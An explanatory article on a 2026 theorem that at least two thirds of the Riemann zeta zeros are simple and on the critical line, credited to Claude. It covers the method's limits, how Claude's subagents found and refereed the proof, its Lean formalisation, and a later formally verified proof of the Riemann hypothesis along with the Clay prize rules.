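Under the Riemann hypothesis, the third moment was already available for λ up to 1. Claude combined it with Bui and Heath-Brown's result that at least 19/27 of the zeros are simple, and raised the conditional lower bound on the proportion of distinct zeros from 84.77% to 85.08%.

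A stronger hypothesis would give more. Suppose that the moments at X ≈ T are those that random-matrix statistics predict for the zeros. The first four are 1, 4/3, 2 and 13/4. Now consider the polynomial

p(x) = 1 − (7/4)x + (2/3)x²,

which is at least 1 whenever x is zero or negative. The share of eigenvalues that are not positive is therefore at most the average of p(x)² over all the eigenvalues. Expanding the square turns this average into a combination of the four moments, which comes to 5/36. At least 31/36 of the eigenvalues are then positive, and the usual step from positive eigenvalues to simple zeros on the line gives

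2 · 31/36 − 1 = 13/18, or 72.2%.

With two moments, the same procedure uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and gives a weaker bound of one half. If all the moments had their predicted values, the share would be 100%, although a negligible proportion of zeros could still lie off the line.

Proving the hypothesis about the fourth moment is at least as hard as settling the questions about prime pairs. It requires a formula for how often two numbers a given distance apart are both products of two prime powers. Knausgård mentions a report that claims to reach 79.62% using moments up to the sixth, but its authors have not yet verified the analytic part.

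### L-functions of degree two

The method works for Dirichlet L-functions because they have about as many zeros as the zeta function. Other L-functions have more complicated factors in their Euler products and more zeros. At large heights, an L-function of degree m has about m times as many zeros as the zeta function, so the L-function of an elliptic curve, which has degree two, has about twice as many.

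For L-functions of degree two, the average gap between zeros is half as long, but the method still uses primes only up to about T. A window of length log T therefore gives only about half as many test functions as zeros, the same ratio as λ = 1/2 gives for the zeta function. The squared norm is then at least 2N for any window, so the bound 2 − R cannot be positive. For the flat window, the heuristic calculation in Claude's first version gives R = 13/6 and a bound of −1/6.

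The bound for the flat window is 2 − 1/λ − λ/3, which is positive only when λ is above 3 − √6, or about 0.55. The same formula covers a Dirichlet character whose modulus grows with the height. If the modulus is about √T, then λ is 2/3 and the share drops to 28%. Claude did not check all the error terms for this case and does not claim it as a theorem.

The method weakens in a similar way on short ranges of heights. Between T and T + T^θ, with θ below 1, the slow waves from neighbouring primes have less room to cancel, so the method can only use primes up to about T^θ. *Simple critical zeros and distinct zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) extends the method to these ranges. Its bound for simple zeros on the line becomes useless when θ is too small, but its bound for distinct zeros stays positive for every fixed θ between 0 and 1.

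### Functions without an Euler product

Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn studied functions that resemble the zeta function but violate the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis. The best-known example is a sum of a(n)/nˢ whose coefficients repeat the pattern 1, κ, −κ, −1, 0, with κ ≈ 0.284. It is a combination of two Dirichlet L-functions modulo 5. It satisfies a functional equation, so its zeros are symmetric about the critical line, but it has no Euler product. One of its zeros off the line is near 0.81 + 85.70i. Epstein zeta functions can also have zeros off the line. They sum 1/Q(m, n)ˢ over pairs of whole numbers, where Q is a quadratic form such as m² + 5n².

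The introductions to all three versions of Claude's paper state that the inputs of the proof also hold for these functions. A remark later in the first version contradicts this, saying that the calculation from primes fails for functions of the Davenport–Heilbronn type and that the method gives no bound for them.

The calculation supports the remark. The example above has no Euler product, so the coefficients c(n) that replace Λ(n) can be nonzero even when n is not a prime power. For instance, c(6) is about 1.94.

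The growth of the coefficients c(n) is the more serious problem. The function has zeros with real part above 1, where its derivative divided by the function is infinite, so the series with coefficients c(n) cannot converge everywhere to the right of σ = 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it would converge there if the sum of |c(n)|² up to x grew no faster than x^(1 + ε) for every ε > 0. The sum must therefore be larger than x^(1 + δ) for some fixed δ > 0 and arbitrarily large x. For the zeta function, the sum of Λ(n)² up to x is only about x log x.

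For the zeta function, the terms with n = m contribute only N/3 to the squared norm. With c(n) in place of Λ(n), their contribution can exceed N by a power of T. The bound 2 − R is then negative, and using fewer terms doesn't help, because the contribution from n = m still grows like a power of X.

The claim in the introductions is true of the general tools, which are the functional equation, an explicit formula and the Montgomery–Vaughan inequality (valid for any coefficients). But the revised paper also lists the Chebyshev and Mertens estimates for Λ(n) as inputs, and these have no equivalent for c(n). The incorrect sentence is still in the revised paper, which no longer includes the correct remark.

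Epstein zeta functions without an Euler product have the same problem with their coefficients. They also have about twice as many zeros as the zeta function, so the limit for degree two would make the method useless for them even if the coefficients were small.

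## How the argument was found and checked

Claude found the proof while trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the problem. According to Anthropic's announcement, none of the roughly 650 ideas Claude tried in the first session worked, and it found the theorem in a second session. Claude produced 31 million tokens (words or parts of words) across the two sessions.

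Most of the detail about the search comes from Anthropic's longer account, which Claude wrote from the logs without human editing. The logs contain the messages and files that the model instances wrote, but not their private reasoning. Nobody has independently verified the intermediate mathematics in the account.

### The attempt on the Riemann hypothesis

The first session produced a file of 106 ideas that had passed Claude's own tests. At the start of the second session, Claude reviewed them again and rejected them all. Each was a restatement of a known theorem, a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a finite calculation that proved nothing general, or close to a tautology. Sumner encouraged Claude to trust its abilities. Claude answered that this was "not a confidence problem I can fix by believing harder", but agreed to try again and to report honestly whatever held up.

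One instance of Claude, the coordinator, talked with Sumner and did almost no mathematics itself. It launched subagents, separate instances that saw only a written brief and the files named in it. Nearly every research brief required the subagent to test its argument on something that violates the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis, such as the Davenport–Heilbronn function. An argument for the hypothesis that works equally well for such a function must contain an error.

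Claude later sorted the sixty subagents by what they had turned out to be for.

| Purpose | Subagents |
|---|---|
| Attempts on the Riemann hypothesis that led nowhere | 30 |
| Refereeing and other checks | 13 |
| Results and tools unrelated to the theorem | 7 |
| Work that was useful for the paper but not for the proof | 6 |
| The proof itself | 2 |
| Searching the literature | 1 |
| Writing the paper | 1 |

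Two of the thirty attempts never ran because Sumner interrupted them. In the others, the first substantial step kept turning out to be Weil's criterion or something equivalent to it, which is as hard to prove as the Riemann hypothesis.

### From negative to positive eigenvalues

A subagent had noticed that ν, the density of zeros calculated from primes, is negative on 21% to 38% of the critical line in the ranges it examined. It built an operator from ν and found between 33 and 153 negative eigenvalues. About twelve hours later, when Sumner asked for "more ideas and directions", the coordinator proposed using these eigenvalues. Weil's form gets its negative directions from off-line pairs, so a limit on the number of negative eigenvalues might also limit the number of off-line pairs. The coordinator gave this problem to a subagent called E2.

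Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* reproduces E2's record. E2 worked for just over three and a half hours on the night of 3 August, without network access. After fifty minutes it concluded that the number of negative eigenvalues would be zero in every range it could compute, and calculations with primes up to a million later confirmed this. The operator with the many negative eigenvalues was not a finite piece of Weil's form, so those eigenvalues gave no information about off-line zeros.

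The inequality was also in the wrong direction. An off-line pair adds either one negative eigenvalue or none to a finite matrix, so the matrix can have fewer negative eigenvalues than there are pairs. Finding no negative eigenvalues doesn't rule out off-line pairs.

Shortly before midnight, after producing almost no output for about 37 minutes, E2 wrote out an argument that counts positive eigenvalues instead. This was the Cauchy–Schwarz argument, which shows that at least half of the zeros lie on the critical line.

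The coordinator had asked E2 in its brief whether negative eigenvalues could give a new proof that a positive proportion of zeros lies on the line. E2 found a way to do this that wasn't in the brief. Claude is therefore not quite right when, in the first version of the paper, it calls the discovery an accident and writes that the work "was not aimed at proportions of zeros at all".

### From one half to two thirds

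The next morning, while another subagent was drafting a paper about the one-half result, Sumner told the coordinator to raise the bound to two thirds. The coordinator assigned subagents to two approaches. One looked for a better window, but this raised the bound only to 50.66%. The other looked for a better way to account for off-line pairs.

The second brief set out Montgomery's argument for two thirds and pointed out what E2 had lost by replacing whole-number multiplicities with real eigenvalues. It recommended higher moments as the most promising remedy, but these did not help. The subagent ran numerical experiments instead. A little over three hours after its launch, it saved the rank–trace inequality and a five-line proof to a file.

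Four minutes later, an infrastructure error ended the run in the middle of a sentence. The coordinator found the file, checked the proof line by line and resumed the subagent, which derived the two-thirds bound in eleven minutes. The final draft was ready about 38 hours after the session began.

That draft proved less than the published theorem. It showed that two thirds of the zeros are on the line, but only that half are both simple and on the line and that three quarters are distinct. After the draft circulated, other instances of Claude acting as referees noticed that dividing the matrix differently gives the stronger bounds of Theorem A.

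### How much came from people and papers

Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement. He also suggested the initial ideas for three early attempts, none of which led to the theorem. Two of his requests changed the course of the search. He asked for more directions, which led to E2, and he asked for two thirds, a request the coordinator had predicted three minutes before he sent it. In the paper, Claude calls him "in every meaningful sense the paper's human co-author", although according to the logs he contributed none of the mathematics in the proof.

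Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped Claude overcome its initial scepticism. Claude thinks it widened the search but could not replace verification. One search is not enough to tell whether the encouragement was necessary.

The logs also show which papers the subagents opened, and none of the downloaded papers supplied a step of the proof. E2 relied on memory and attributed the closest result it knew to Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh. A literature search then confirmed that their unconditional theorem already contained E2's calculation from primes, and found no earlier use of positive eigenvalues together with the squared norm. But the logs don't record what the model had learned in training, so they can't show how much of the argument it recalled.

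Claude's account lists about thirty works that subagents opened while checking and writing up the theorem. Anthropic's announcement states that subagents downloaded 54 papers to check whether the result was already known. This appears to be a mix-up, because in Claude's account the 54 were other papers, fetched for unrelated attempts.

### Review by other instances of Claude

The coordinator responded to E2's result with "my prior is that it's wrong". It launched three referees, told each to look for a specific kind of error, and forbade them to read one another's reports.

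Referee A examined whether zeros outside the chosen heights could add positive eigenvalues. It tested hundreds of invented off-line zeros near the edges of the range, with none on the line, and the bound never became positive. Referee B checked that the calculation from primes did not rely on the Riemann hypothesis. Referee C checked the linear algebra and applied the argument to Davenport–Heilbronn and Epstein functions. This produced no false results, because the functions' coefficients grow too fast for the method to give a useful bound.

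The referees found a gap in E2's proof. E2 had replaced its test functions with a perpendicular set, and its justification for this was wrong. Referee A suggested keeping the original functions, and a fourth referee worked out the details. Another subagent rederived the results about primes without seeing E2's proof.

Two more referees examined the rank–trace inequality. One proved it independently in under two minutes, and the paper uses that proof. The other was at least 99% confident in the inequality, but gave the whole two-thirds theorem only about a 40% chance of being correct, because it had not examined the number theory behind it.

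These reviews improved the proof, but all the reviewers were instances of the same model and could miss the same errors. The coordinator decided that further internal review would add little and that a person should read the proof next.

### Review by mathematicians

Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman of Anthropic studied the argument, rederived it independently, and produced the informal note for experts. According to Claude's revised paper, they take responsibility for any remaining errors. Their work means that two people can explain and defend the proof, but both have an interest in Anthropic's success.

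Two mathematicians outside Anthropic, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, read the manuscript on short notice and sent comments. Conrey had set earlier records with mollifiers, and Goldston had co-written the papers that posed the question Claude answered. Anthropic thanks them but doesn't report what they concluded, so their reading is weaker evidence than a journal's referee reports. Youness Lamzouri's later proof is a better outside check because it reaches the same constants without the matrix.

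### Numerical checks

Claude used three separately written programs, with different windows, to compare the matrix calculated from primes with the one calculated from zeros. A wrong sign or a missing factor in the explicit formula would have made the two disagree. The largest differences ranged from about one part in a million of the largest entry down to one part in a hundred million, for the matrix with 436 rows. Claude attributes them to the high zeros that the calculation left out.

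E2 also took a slightly different matrix and used primes alone to calculate how many positive eigenvalues its trace and squared norm guarantee. That number was 76.6% of the number of zeros just below height 10,000, 76.2% just below 50,000 and 75.7% just below a million. The predicted limit is 75%.

Other tests used invented zeros to see whether the method would ever guarantee more zeros on the line than there were. With 255 simple zeros on the line and 128 off-line pairs, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound guaranteed only 22. When every zero was in an off-line pair, the bound was always negative. Claude also tested the rank–trace inequality on 100,000 random matrices and 300 chosen to break it, and found no counterexample.

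None of this proves the theorem, which is about the limit as T tends to infinity. All the known zeros at these heights are on the line anyway. The tests make an error in the formulas unlikely, but they can't show that the error terms become negligible at great heights. The same is true of the 31 checks of the constants that Claude ran with computer algebra.

### The Lean proof

Claude and Eric Easley, an Anthropic employee, wrote a version of the proof that Lean can check from beginning to end. It builds on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. They added von Neumann's trace inequality and Sylvester's law of inertia, which Mathlib lacked. The Lean version also includes proofs of the number theory that the paper cites, such as the explicit formula and the Montgomery–Vaughan inequality. Some of these build on PrimeNumberTheoremAnd, a community project to formalise results about primes.

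A reader who trusts Lean doesn't need to follow the proof, but must still check that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. The formal statement of part (i) of Theorem A is as follows.

| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ ε > 0,` | For every positive number ε |
| `∃ T0 : ℝ,` | there is a real number T₀ |
| `∀ T ≥ T0,` | such that for every T from T₀ onwards, |
| `(2 / 3 - ε) * (Ncount T (2 * T) : ℝ)` | two thirds minus ε, times the number of zeros with heights between T and 2T, |
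| `≤ N0simple T (2 * T)` | is at most the number of simple zeros on the critical line between those heights. |

The label `: ℝ` in the fourth line makes Lean treat a whole number as a real number, so it can be multiplied by a fraction. No assumptions come before the first line, so the statement is unconditional.

The two counts depend on a few definitions:

- A nontrivial zero is a complex number ρ with `riemannZeta ρ = 0` and a real part strictly between 0 and 1. The function `riemannZeta` is Mathlib's own, so the authors of the proof could not define a more convenient one.
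- The multiplicity `zeroMult ρ` is the order to which the function vanishes at ρ.
- `Ncount` adds up the multiplicities of all nontrivial zeros with heights above the lower limit and at most the upper one.
- `N0simple` counts the zeros in the same range that satisfy both `ρ.re = 1 / 2` and `zeroMult ρ = 1`.

The number of zeros between T and 2T is finite for every T, and the Lean version includes the Riemann–von Mangoldt formula, which gives the size of that number. This matters because Lean assigns the size 0 to an infinite set and the value 0 to a sum with infinitely many nonzero terms. If there were infinitely many zeros in the range, `Ncount` would be 0 and the inequality would be trivially true.

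Lean can also list the axioms on which a proof depends. Here there are three, all standard in Mathlib:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when objects are grouped into classes, related objects belong to the same class.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from any collection that is not empty.

Lean lets authors leave a gap in a proof with the placeholder `sorry`, but the gap would appear in this list as an extra axiom.

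The project also restates its main theorems in short files that use only Mathlib. A tool called comparator checks the proof against these files, which guards against a misleading definition hidden in the larger project. Anthropic reports that the proof passes. Similar statements cover the five sixths, the constants from the cosine-shaped window, Dirichlet L-functions and the simple zeros of ξ′ on the line.

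The Lean proof is the strongest evidence that Theorems A and B are correct, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement or a referee's care. It doesn't check the paper's text. The revised paper contains mistakes about the old record, some error bounds and Davenport–Heilbronn functions, but they don't affect the proof.

### Reactions and credit

James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Howlett that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one. He called it "a genuinely interesting mathematical contribution". Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology saw it as further evidence that AI can do interesting research as well as solve specific problems that people give it.

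The logs partly support Sutherland's point. Sumner asked about the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude itself turned to the proportion of zeros on the line. But after Claude reached one half, Sumner set it a specific target.

Maynard also praised Anthropic for avoiding hype and crediting earlier work. But the first version of the paper mentioned Aryan only in passing and attributed "every analytic ingredient" to Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh. The revision corrected this. Both versions left out Ki and Lee's record for distinct zeros. Ye's question about combining older papers is about whether the result is new, not whether the proof is correct.

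## What the result means for the Riemann hypothesis and its prize

The August theorem does not prove the Riemann hypothesis, because it is about a share of the nontrivial zeros and the hypothesis is about all of them. Even a share of 100% would not have proved the hypothesis.

### Why 100% is not all

For example, the statement that no whole number is a perfect square is false, with infinitely many exceptions, even though it holds for 99.9% of the whole numbers up to a million and for 100% in the limit. A theorem putting 100% of the zeros on the critical line could likewise have left infinitely many off it.

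The error terms in Claude's proof suggest how many exceptions such a theorem might allow. Suppose a better version of the argument had reached 100% with the same errors. At T = 10¹², the margins at the two ends of the range contain about eight million zeros, all of which the proof discards. The largest error is a constant times N · log log T/log T. If the constant were 1, this would be about half a trillion of the 4.2 trillion zeros between T and 2T. As T grows, both errors increase without limit, even though they become negligible compared with N.

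Proving the hypothesis by counting would require an error that stays below 2. Zeros off the line come in pairs, so if more than N − 2 zeros were on the line in every range from T to 2T, there could be no exceptions.

In 1914, Bohr and Landau proved a result of this kind, that 100% of the zeros lie within any fixed distance of the line, and the hypothesis was still open 112 years later.

The error in the predicted number of primes up to x depends on how far to the right the zeros extend. A theorem about 67.2% of the zeros, or even 100%, still allows a few exceptions with real parts close to 1, so on its own it does not improve the known bounds on that error.

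In August, James Maynard told Howlett that even on a very optimistic view there was "no pathway" from any of these approaches to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof. Claude's revised paper concludes that "RH itself is out of reach of the mechanism", even if every moment of the matrix had its predicted value.

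A rough calculation suggests that a single counterexample, anywhere in the critical strip, would be too small to distinguish from the error the proof allows. An isolated off-line pair of zeros adds 2 + 2S² to the squared norm of the matrix, where S is the overlap between the two zeros. S is largest for pairs far from the line, but no zero is more than 1/2 away, so the contribution stays below T for large T. The allowed error in the squared norm is of order T · log log T.

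### The rules of the prize

The hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute, a foundation that supports mathematics, selected in 2000. It set aside $1 million for each. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), in a version its board adopted in September 2018, sets out the path to an award:

1. Someone must solve the whole problem as the official description defines it. A paper on closely related questions does not count if it fails to address the ones in the description.
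2. A "qualifying outlet" must publish the solution. Normally this is a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, with a named editorial board and a published refereeing process.
3. At least two years must pass after publication.
4. The solution must gain general acceptance among mathematicians worldwide. To judge this, the Institute may look at independent articles and books about the solution, conferences that discuss it and awards that recognise it.
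5. The Institute then decides whether the solution merits detailed consideration. If so, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two or more of them experts in the field, and makes the final decision after their report.

Nobody can apply. The Institute accepts no direct submissions, doesn't explain its decisions, and normally keeps records of its deliberations private for fifty years.

The Institute could also have awarded the full prize to someone who found a zero off the critical line, after putting the counterexample through the same procedure. If the hypothesis had survived in a slightly altered form, the finder might instead have received a smaller sum from other funds.

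The August theorem does not qualify for the prize because it does not settle the Riemann hypothesis. It leaves almost a third of the zeros undecided, and neither Claude nor Anthropic presented it as a solution. Publication in a journal and two years of scrutiny would not have changed this. A proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the critical line would not qualify either, because that figure is a limiting proportion and still allows exceptions.

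### The proof of November 2026

Levent Alpöge, one of the two Anthropic mathematicians who had checked the August proof, announced a proof of the full hypothesis on Friday 20 November. He said the discovery came late the previous Sunday night, according to ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). He had worked on it with Claude, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line".

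Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026), he explained that a full written argument would be extremely long and that he had not yet mastered all of its mathematics. Brian Conrey, who had read the August manuscript before publication, told AFP, the newspaper's news agency, that he "really did not see this coming at all". He expected simpler proofs to follow.

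The code runs to about 17 million lines in 175,187 files and ends in five theorems. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the files, puts their content in words:

- Every zero of ζ other than −2, −4, −6 and so on has real part 1/2.
- Whatever the Dirichlet character χ, all the zeros of L(s, χ) inside the critical strip (its edges excluded) lie on the critical line.

The second statement is the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Both statements apply to every zero individually, at any height, and neither involves an ε or a threshold T₀, unlike the formal version of the August theorem.

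The Lean and Mathlib communities based their certificate of 21 November on four criteria. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement. Finally, several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that set theory is consistent. Using several checkers reduces the risk that a flaw in Lean has let an error through.

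The communities' certificate covers only the hypothesis for ζ. The evidence for the generalised version comes from individual mathematicians. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported on the day of the announcement that all five theorems matched their independent statements and used only Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explained why the five Lean statements express the two hypotheses and repeated the main checks on University of Waterloo computers. All his checks had passed by 21 November.

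Conrey's expectation soon came true, at least for the code. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. The next day Rubinstein reported that six proof checkers had accepted it in a five-hour run.

Human understanding of the proof is much less advanced. Rubinstein has also produced a 265-page draft guide to the proof for ζ, written with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality about prime powers, but reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements that it doesn't prove, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for those.

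### Does it build on the August theorem?

The known outline of the November proof is quite different. For ζ, it works with the sum

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + 1.577…y, with n running up to y,

where 1.577… is 1 plus Euler's constant. Apart from the constant log 2π and some very small terms, G(y) is a sum of waves, one for each zero ρ, with an amplitude that grows like y to the power of the zero's real part. If every zero is on the line, the waves together can never exceed about 0.046√y. At y = 10, for instance, G is 1.861 and log 2π is 1.838. The difference of 0.023 is well below the limit of 0.146.

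*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages:

1. Arithmetic provides an upper bound. For any small ε, certain combinations of sums like G, taken over families of characters, are at most x^(1/2 + 9ε) for every x in a window from Y to Y^(3/2), and there are such windows at arbitrarily large Y. The proof of this bound is the hard part. It uses chains of about √x theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another, together with tools from algebraic number theory.
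2. Analysis turns the bound into a statement about zeros. A zero to the right of the critical line would contribute a wave that eventually grows faster than the bound allows. The combinations have positive coefficients, so different characters cannot cancel the wave. An upper bound is sufficient because every wave has crests as well as troughs.
3. The functional equation completes the proof. If there are no zeros to the right of the line, there are none to the left either.

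None of these stages counts zeros or uses pair correlation or the rank–trace inequality. The Lean code also suggests that the proof is independent of the August theorem. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, Alpöge's library depends directly only on Mathlib, so it doesn't import the separate project that contains the August proof. Alpöge and Claude could still have copied individual lemmas or taken ideas from the earlier work, but the outline doesn't use the August theorem, which is consistent with Maynard's judgement of its methods.

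### The prize after November

Hours after the announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute's website still listed the hypothesis as unsolved. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the news historic but told the Associated Press that the journey to "a place of real understanding will be long and difficult".

The Clay Mathematics Institute takes the same position in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December. It accepts that Alpöge announced a formally verified proof, and looks forward to "rigorous human understanding" of it. The institute acknowledges that its rules date from when formal verification was much less developed, but defends the principles behind them, which concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding. The update doesn't announce an award or a change to the rules.

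A Lean library on a personal website is not a refereed publication. The rules allow the Institute to relax its requirements for where a solution is published if experts advise that the solution is likely to be correct, but the two-year wait would still apply. Even if the Institute accepted the release of 20 November as publication, it could not award the prize before November 2028. If a journal published a written proof in 2027, the earliest possible award would be in 2029.

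It is also unclear who would receive the money. The rules allow an award to one person, or to several solvers or their heirs, but do not cover a proof found largely by an AI system. They require the Institute to consider whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and allow it to include the people behind those insights in the award. The August theorem could affect the prize only through this rule, and so far there is no sign that the November proof depends on the theorem.

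### What remains for the zeta function

The August theorem's claim about the critical line was superseded after 102 days, because all the nontrivial zeros are now known to be there. Its claim that at least 67.25% of them are simple doesn't follow from the Riemann hypothesis, because zeros can all be on the line without being simple. For example, ζ(s)² has the same zeros as ζ, but none of them is simple.

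However, the proof of the hypothesis also turned every result that had assumed it into a theorem, and some of those results are stronger than Claude's. The table compares the August bounds for the best windows with those that Claude's paper lists as conditional on the hypothesis.

| Zeros | August 2026 | Formerly conditional on the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Simple zeros of ζ | 67.25% | 70.37% (Bui and Heath-Brown) |
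| Distinct zeros of ζ | 83.62% | 84.77% (Chirre, Gonçalves and de Laat); 85.08% (Claude) |
| Simple zeros of ξ′ | 86.86% | 88.25% (Chirre, Gonçalves and de Laat) |
| Distinct zeros of ξ′ | 93.43% | 94.12% (Chirre, Gonçalves and de Laat) |

Later improvements to the August argument don't change this. Knausgård's 67.35% for simple zeros and 83.90% for distinct zeros are also below the formerly conditional bounds. Lamzouri's lower bound of 83.62% on the average of the share of simple zeros and the share on the line now adds nothing. With the share on the line at 100%, it implies only that at least 67.25% of the zeros are simple, which is the August figure.

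Chirre, Gonçalves and de Laat also have a bound of 67.92% for simple zeros. Like Montgomery, they start from the pair correlation function F(α) for α up to 1, but they add the fact that F is never negative for larger α. Their bound is slightly better than 67.25%, but the best of these bounds is still Bui and Heath-Brown's 19/27, or 70.37%.

The highest bound for distinct zeros of ζ, Claude's 85.08%, comes from adding the third moment of the matrix. The argument starts from the expression

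m/2 + (2m² − m³)/18, plus 4/9 if m = 1.

It equals 1 when the multiplicity m is 1, 2 or 3, and is smaller than 1 for every higher multiplicity. Adding it up over the distinct zeros therefore gives at most N_d, so

N_d ≥ N/2 + (4/9)Nˢ − (1/18) Σ (m³ − 2m²).

When all the zeros are on the line, a general theorem on symmetric matrices, the Schur–Horn theorem, shows that the last sum is at most the sum of λ³ − 2λ² over the eigenvalues λ of G. For the flat window, the sum of the cubes is 2N and the sum of the squares is 4N/3, so this comes to −2N/3. Using Bui and Heath-Brown's bound for Nˢ, the total is

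(1/2 + 4/9 · 19/27 + 1/27)N ≈ 0.8498N.

A window chosen for this purpose raises the figure to 85.08%.

None of these theorems shows that all zeros are simple. Even Montgomery's pair correlation conjecture would imply only that the proportion of simple zeros is 100%, which still allows infinitely many multiple zeros.

### What remains for L-functions

If the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, all the nontrivial zeros of Dirichlet L-functions likewise lie on the critical line. Theorem B would then add only that, for each fixed primitive character, at least 67.25% of the zeros are simple and at least 83.62% are distinct. Montgomery's older argument gives the same constants when there are no pairs of zeros off the line.

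So far, the August method has not placed zeros on the line for any function whose own Riemann hypothesis is still open. The five November theorems don't cover L-functions of degree two, such as those of elliptic curves, but the August bound is negative for these functions, so it doesn't show that any of their zeros lie on the line. The method also fails for Davenport–Heilbronn functions, which do have zeros off the line, because their coefficients grow too fast.

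Claude's August proof of 67.25% has a practical advantage over the stronger bounds, because it takes 17 pages and a number theorist can follow every step. Getting 70.37% without assumptions requires combining Bui and Heath-Brown's paper with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that so far exists in full only as computer code. Claude's proof also shows that Montgomery's two-thirds bound can be proved without assuming the hypothesis.
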